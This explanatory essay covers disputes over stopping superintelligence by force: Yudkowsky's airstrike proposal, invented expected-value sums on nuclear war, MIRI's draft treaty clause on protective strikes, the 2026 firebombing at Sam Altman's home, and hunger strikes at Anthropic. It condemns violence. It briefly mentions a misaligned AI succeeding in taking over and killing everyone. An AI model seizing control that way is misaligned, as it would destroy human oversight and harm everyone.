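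A critic on the EA Forum asked readers to imagine that Xi Jinping became convinced AI was about to kill everyone and gave the United States six months to ban AI research before China bombed Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply below 1%. It would be more likely to speed up its research and hide its data centres, and China would then have to back down or start a war. A broad coalition would have far more leverage over an isolated North Korea than China has over the United States in this scenario, but a threat against Russia would be uncomfortably similar to China's.

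If we count only expected deaths, the risk of nuclear war worth accepting to enforce the ban depends on how much enforcement reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 2 billion of the 8 billion people alive (the numbers in this example are invented, and are not Yudkowsky's). If enforcement cuts the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, it saves 800 million lives in expectation, which equals the expected deaths from a 40% chance of nuclear war. If it cuts the risk of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points, it saves 8 million lives in expectation, which equals the expected deaths from a 0.4% chance of nuclear war.

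Two people who disagree only about how likely AI is to kill everyone can reach opposite conclusions about the same policy. Suppose enforcing a ban would remove a tenth of whatever risk exists. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain would expect a reduction of about 10 percentage points, while someone who puts the risk at 1% would expect a reduction of 0.1 points. Suppose both also think there is a one-in-ten chance that a nuclear power defies the ban, and a one-in-five chance that striking it leads to nuclear war, which makes the chance of war 2%. The first person should then support the policy, and the second should oppose it.

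Much of the disagreement over the article was of this kind. One EA Forum commenter said that the plan made sense for someone who put the risk of extinction above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. Another answered that even a 15% risk should make people far more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war. With the invented numbers, the second commenter is right, since a 15% risk would justify accepting up to a 6% chance of war.

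The chance that AI will cause human extinction is unsettled. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put it at around 10%. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) reports that Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Kraus considers such confidence premature because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, or how the world will change before one exists. He adds that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

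People can also disagree about how much the airstrikes would reduce the danger. The critic with the Silicon Valley example pointed out that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war could also put enormous sums into alignment research and cut off a defiant country's chips and internet access. If those measures worked, an airstrike would have less danger left to remove.

The count of deaths leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent, and including them favours enforcement. Someone who believes extinction is nearly certain without enforcement could also accept almost any risk of nuclear war, because most of the people it killed would have died anyway. But a nuclear war could destroy the governments and inspectors that kept the ban in place, leaving the survivors with the same danger. The count also leaves out what people would lose by giving up more advanced AI,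 and whether anyone has the right to impose the risk on people who had no say. Above all, its inputs are guesses, and a large enough error in any of them would reverse the answer.

### The 2025 book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares kept the proposal in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They propose that an international coalition destroy rogue data centres by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes this passage, calls the plan "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and says it would keep the world on a permanent wartime footing.

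In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept limited military action, "or even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to escalate". They expect few countries to defy a ban, because leaders who understood the danger would see that building a superintelligence was suicide. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. However, Iran had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the strike is a weak precedent for action against countries that never signed a ban.

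MIRI's current draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, turns the idea into detailed rules. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This limit is low, since developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times as much computation by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000, would have to move to a monitored facility.

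Article XII, called "Protective Actions", covers the use of force. If there is credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to, a member state may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military action. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not use the action to take territory or change a regime. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and why, and what would make it stop. Most treaties leave such threats implicit, but Scher and colleagues think that spelling them out strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to write down limits.

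Those limits matter because states can also use force capriciously. The first commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that a state's use of force makes it predictable. The commenter argued that Parliament's force in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the king was violating. Modern states also make exceptions to their own rules, for example when prosecutors choose whom to charge.

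The draft only partly meets this objection. Each member decides for itself whether the evidence is credible, and states can get this badly wrong, as the United States and its allies did over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction in 2003. The treaty's Executive Council reviews an attack only after it has begun. MIRI says the Council decides by unanimous consensus, with the United States and China as its first members, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. *Article XII* of the version published with the book also required the Council to report on each action to a conference of all the parties, but the November 2025 draft dropped that requirement.

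Members also promise not to retaliate against a properly conducted strike, but countries outside the treaty have made no such promise. A member that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure it cannot pursue superintelligence. After it leaves, Article XII still applies to it as a non-member.

Requiring the Council's approval before any strike would make the use of force more predictable, but it would also let one member protect an ally's illegal project until the others ran out of time. Scher and colleagues try to reduce this problem with short deadlines: a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. They hope this is fast enough that other states will wait for a ruling before attacking. They admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

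## Why do effective altruists and rationalists condemn violence against AI companies?

A contributor to the EA Forum predicted that there would be violence at the fringes of the movement against dangerous AI as it grew. This was likely, since any large movement will include a few people who are violent or very ill. In 2025, a former leader of the protest group Stop AI disappeared after hinting at violence against OpenAI, and another campaigner called AI companies to warn their security teams. In April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home.

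### What happened on 10 April 2026

The most detailed account is an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). It alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m., setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, kerosene, a lighter and a document.

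The document is the main evidence of motive. According to Villalobos, it opposed AI, had a section about "our impending extinction", and listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors. Its author wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to commit such crimes.

These are allegations, and the defence disputes that they amount to attempted murder. Newsday (2026) reported that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* quoted his public defender accusing prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder". She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. Courthouse News reported the prosecution's complaint that the defence had blacked out most of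 a doctor's report.

He also faces two federal charges. The more serious, attempting to destroy property with explosives, carries five to 20 years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). In July a state judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). As of July, no court had ruled on his guilt.

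He had little known connection to organised activism. He had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. None was an explicit call to violence, and he had no formal role in the group or its campaigns, according to the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. A LessWrong commenter repeated hearsay that PauseAI and Stop AI had both rejected his interest in violence. Nobody has shown whether the server influenced him or he sought it out because of his existing beliefs.

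### Who condemned it

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, responded the same day. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" and said that intimidation had no place in the debate either.

PauseAI also condemned the attack unequivocally, but added that a thriving pause movement was the peaceful path that would prevent such extreme situations. Mowshowitz thought this addition risked inflaming the situation for little gain. He was harsher about Stop AI, which had had an explicit policy of nonviolence since it began. He called a statement by its activist Guido Reichstadter "quite bad". In his own post, he rejected violence, threats and even the implication of violence, with the state's enforcement of the law as the only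 exception. Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted Altman not to fear "fire in the night".

### Wrong, or merely useless?

Mowshowitz wrote that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". This reason for condemning the attack would hold even if someone proved that burning down an office would slow AI by a year.

But a bare prohibition may not persuade someone who believes he is defending 8 billion people. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* asked whether any fundamental principle makes violence by private people always wrong. Most moral and legal traditions allow force in defence of others, but only if the threat is imminent, there is no peaceful alternative, and the force can stop the threat. An executive at home in the middle of the night is not about to kill anyone, people can still campaign for laws, and hurting him would not end the danger. So people who reject an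 absolute rule should still conclude that attacking him is wrong, though their conclusion depends partly on facts.

Yudkowsky relied almost entirely on the last of those facts. He argued that if Demis Hassabis decided to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google closed the whole lab, its researchers would join competitors, and Nvidia would sell the chips to someone else. No single researcher is essential either, because if one never makes the next discovery, another will make a different one a few months later. Stopping one coal plant prevents some warming, but in his view stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

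OpenAI's history mostly supports him. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The work would have continued there. But the staff evidently did not think Altman was easy to replace, and he was back within a week.

Delay can also have value even if other labs would replace one that closed. A commenter pointed out that closing a leading lab might gain months to pass laws or make progress on alignment. Yudkowsky's comparison, that killing puppies does not cure a child's cancer, doesn't account for this. Another commenter objected that an attacker presumably thinks Altman is part of the cause, and suggested comparing the attacker instead to someone who kills smokers to stop his daughter's cancer from returning. That plan is just as monstrous and useless, but it involves the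 same mistake as the attacker's reasoning, which is to treat anything connected with a danger as a way of controlling it.

Some readers, disturbed by the emphasis on futility, asked whether Yudkowsky would approve of terrorism if it worked. He replied that he had said no such thing, and linked to his 2008 essay on why people should not trust themselves when they conclude that the ends justify the means. Mowshowitz considers the readers' question perhaps the worst argument of all. He thinks people stress that violence fails because this is less obvious than its immorality, which nearly everyone already accepts.

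That is a fair defence of most people who condemned the attack, but the critics have a better case against Yudkowsky than Mowshowitz allows. As in "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky passed over the moral argument, this time because some people would find it unconvincing, whereas "it would not work" answers everyone. But that answer only persuades people who share his forecast that violence would fail. One sympathetic LessWrong reader explained that outsiders are uneasy when they hear a long argument that terrorism is impractical, instead of a simple statement that it is wrong, because someone who has abandoned the familiar moral rules might do anything. The same reader suggested that the reason for these rules still applies in an emergency, because people most need to be able to trust each other when the world is in danger, but was not sure this could be proved.

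### Does violence damage the cause?

If delaying superintelligence has some value, the practical case against violence depends heavily on how much it harms lawful efforts. Suppose an attack delayed superintelligence by a month and so cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If the public reaction made an international ban 1 percentage point less likely, and a ban would cut the risk by 50 points, the backlash would add 0.5 points of risk, five times what the delay removed. These numbers are invented, and others could reverse the result, so evidence about the actual backlash matters.

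Yudkowsky says statistics show that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in states with functioning police. The best-known figures come from Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. But these were mass campaigns to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence, not to change one policy. The comparison may also overstate the advantage of nonviolence, because people are more likely to take up arms where the regime is brutal and any campaign would struggle.

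Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) handles that problem better. He studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved 1.6 to 2.5% towards the Democrats in presidential elections. He used rainfall to isolate the effect of violent protest in 1968, because rain keeps people off the streets but has no obvious connection with their politics. He estimated that the violence moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9% towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the election.

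Other riots have had the opposite effect. In *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019), Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands compared votes on local ballot measures before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Support for liberal policies rose markedly, apparently because the riot led more Black and white residents to vote.

One commenter doubted that a movement would lose much sympathy if it had a large official wing that disavowed violence. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described invented protest groups to nearly 2,800 people. When one group used radical tactics, participants found a moderate group in the same movement more reasonable and supported it more. However, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found no such benefit in their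 2015 study of 106 real, mainly nonviolent campaigns. Campaigns with an armed struggle alongside them attracted fewer participants, which made them less likely to succeed.

None of this research is about a lone man with a firebomb. Max Abrahms came a little closer in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), which examined 28 groups that the United States had designated as terrorist organisations. Together they achieved three of their 42 policy goals, or 7%. But these were organisations, some with thousands of members, and their low success rate doesn't show whether they would have done better by peaceful means.

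A commenter who had reviewed the literature on protests was 90% confident that peaceful protests work, 80% confident that violent ones do not, and only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. Others thought even these estimates were too confident. They argued that few researchers want to write a paper concluding that violence works, and that reviewers may not want to approve one. Movements that win by force also tend to hide or justify it afterwards. The Los Angeles study shows that journals sometimes publish such findings, but we can't infer from one example how many go unpublished. As evidence that violence can work, one of these critics cited former members of the Weathermen, an American militant group of the 1970s, who now hold university posts. Their careers are poor evidence, because the group never got the revolution it wanted.

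Some accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, taunt people worried about AI for not being violent. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that accelerationists expect violence to help them and hurt his side. But they may simply enjoy calling their opponents hypocrites, whether or not anyone acts on it, which would explain the taunts just as well. The attack also didn't repel everyone. The reaction Mowshowitz found scariest was in the comments on an Instagram post, where ordinary users with no connection to AI safety were cheering.

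Violence therefore probably doesn't help and carries a serious risk of doing harm, but Yudkowsky's phrase "say the numbers" overstates the statistical evidence. For an attack on one executive, the replaceability argument is stronger than the statistics. The moral argument against violence doesn't depend on the statistics or on replaceability.

### Do warnings of extinction incite violence?

After the attack, some figures in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, and Dean Ball, a former one, argued that warnings of certain extinction lead to violence.

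This argument doesn't require anyone to want violence, or most listeners to be dangerous. Suppose 50 million people hear that a handful of executives are about to kill them and their children. If one listener in 10 million reacts violently, there will be five attacks. The speakers can foresee that some attacks will happen without knowing who will commit them. Telling the audience that violence is ineffective may not help, because a person in a mental health crisis is not comparing strategies. The document that police say they found on the suspect discussed humanity's impending extinction.

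A claim does not become false because someone might act on it. Yudkowsky mocks the opposite view as a belief that the laws of physics prevent a fact from being true if it could be used to argue for violence. He points out that people in 1945 could believe the spread of nuclear weapons would end in nuclear war and still not attack the owners of uranium mines. Instead, they built an international system to limit the weapons. If superintelligence might kill everyone, a rule against saying so would make that outcome much harder to prevent.

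The charge would also silence far more people than its supporters intend, because it holds speakers responsible for how any unstable listener might react. Mowshowitz notes that some accelerationists call anyone who delays AI a murderer because AI could cure diseases. He also notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus reported an investor calling for violence against him. The same standard would rule out much political speech, since politicians of both American parties routinely describe their opponents in terms that could provoke an unstable listener.

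Even when people are entitled to make a claim, how they word it still matters. Mowshowitz asks people to stop calling lab staff murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the labs brought an attack on themselves, even if they believe it. He defends the sentence "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" for those who think it true, because it describes cause and effect without assigning moral blame. This distinction is sensible, but a frightened reader may miss it, since it is easy to go from "this will kill everyone" to "these people are killing everyone". Speakers who don't think extinction is certain can also say so. Someone who puts the risk at 10% but talks as though it were 100% is misleading the audience as well as alarming it.

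Yudkowsky thinks leaders owe their followers a clear request to behave, and that nobody can expect this to work every time, given how common mental illness is. He is right that leaders aren't to blame when it fails, but their duty goes a little further than he suggests. The campaigner who warned the companies' security teams in 2025 did something more useful than issuing another statement. Newspapers have duties too. Two days after the firebombing, the San Francisco Standard reported what it believed was a second attack on Altman's home and printed the address. OpenAI later said that this second incident had nothing to do with Altman.

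### Hunger strikes and blockades

Most of those who condemned the firebombing accept peaceful protest, but they disagree about breaking the law. PauseAI rejects all illegal activity. Stop AI has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices but rejects violence, which it defines to include property damage. Practical reasons support this broad definition. A fire set to destroy a building believed to be empty can kill someone inside, and owners may use force to defend their property. The public will also probably consider arson violent, whatever activists call it. A few cases of arson and of spikes driven into trees were enough to attach the word "ecoterrorism" to an overwhelmingly peaceful environmental movement.

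In November 2026 the protests moved to Anthropic, where AI researchers and local residents demonstrated at the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading (Katsuyama, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, 2026). Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside. According to Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026), he wants the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. His other demands include that it stop developing AI altogether and that it spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He listed eight conditions and said he would end the strike if the company met any one of them (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026).

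Yudkowsky's replaceability argument applies to some of these demands. If Anthropic alone stopped training models, its competitors would carry on, and its researchers could join them. The demand to lobby for a treaty avoids this problem because a treaty would bind everyone. A hunger strike's most realistic purpose may be to draw attention to the danger, which it can do even if the company concedes nothing. Reichstadter held one outside the same building in September 2025, and Anthropic did not stop its work.

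Blockades carry more risk of putting people off. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments and found that actions such as blocking traffic typically reduced support for a movement, even among people who already sympathised with it. The dilemma is that the same actions attract publicity. A hunger strike inconveniences almost nobody but still applies pressure. According to *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026), Callender said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to continue for more than 40 days, and he has talked of targeting OpenAI next.

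By 2 December he had gone ten days without food. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. A hunger striker threatens nobody else, so the moral objection to the firebombing does not apply to him, but some of that caution is still worth having. If he weighed one life against 8 billion, he would conclude that he should never stop, and that reasoning is no more reliable when the life is his own.
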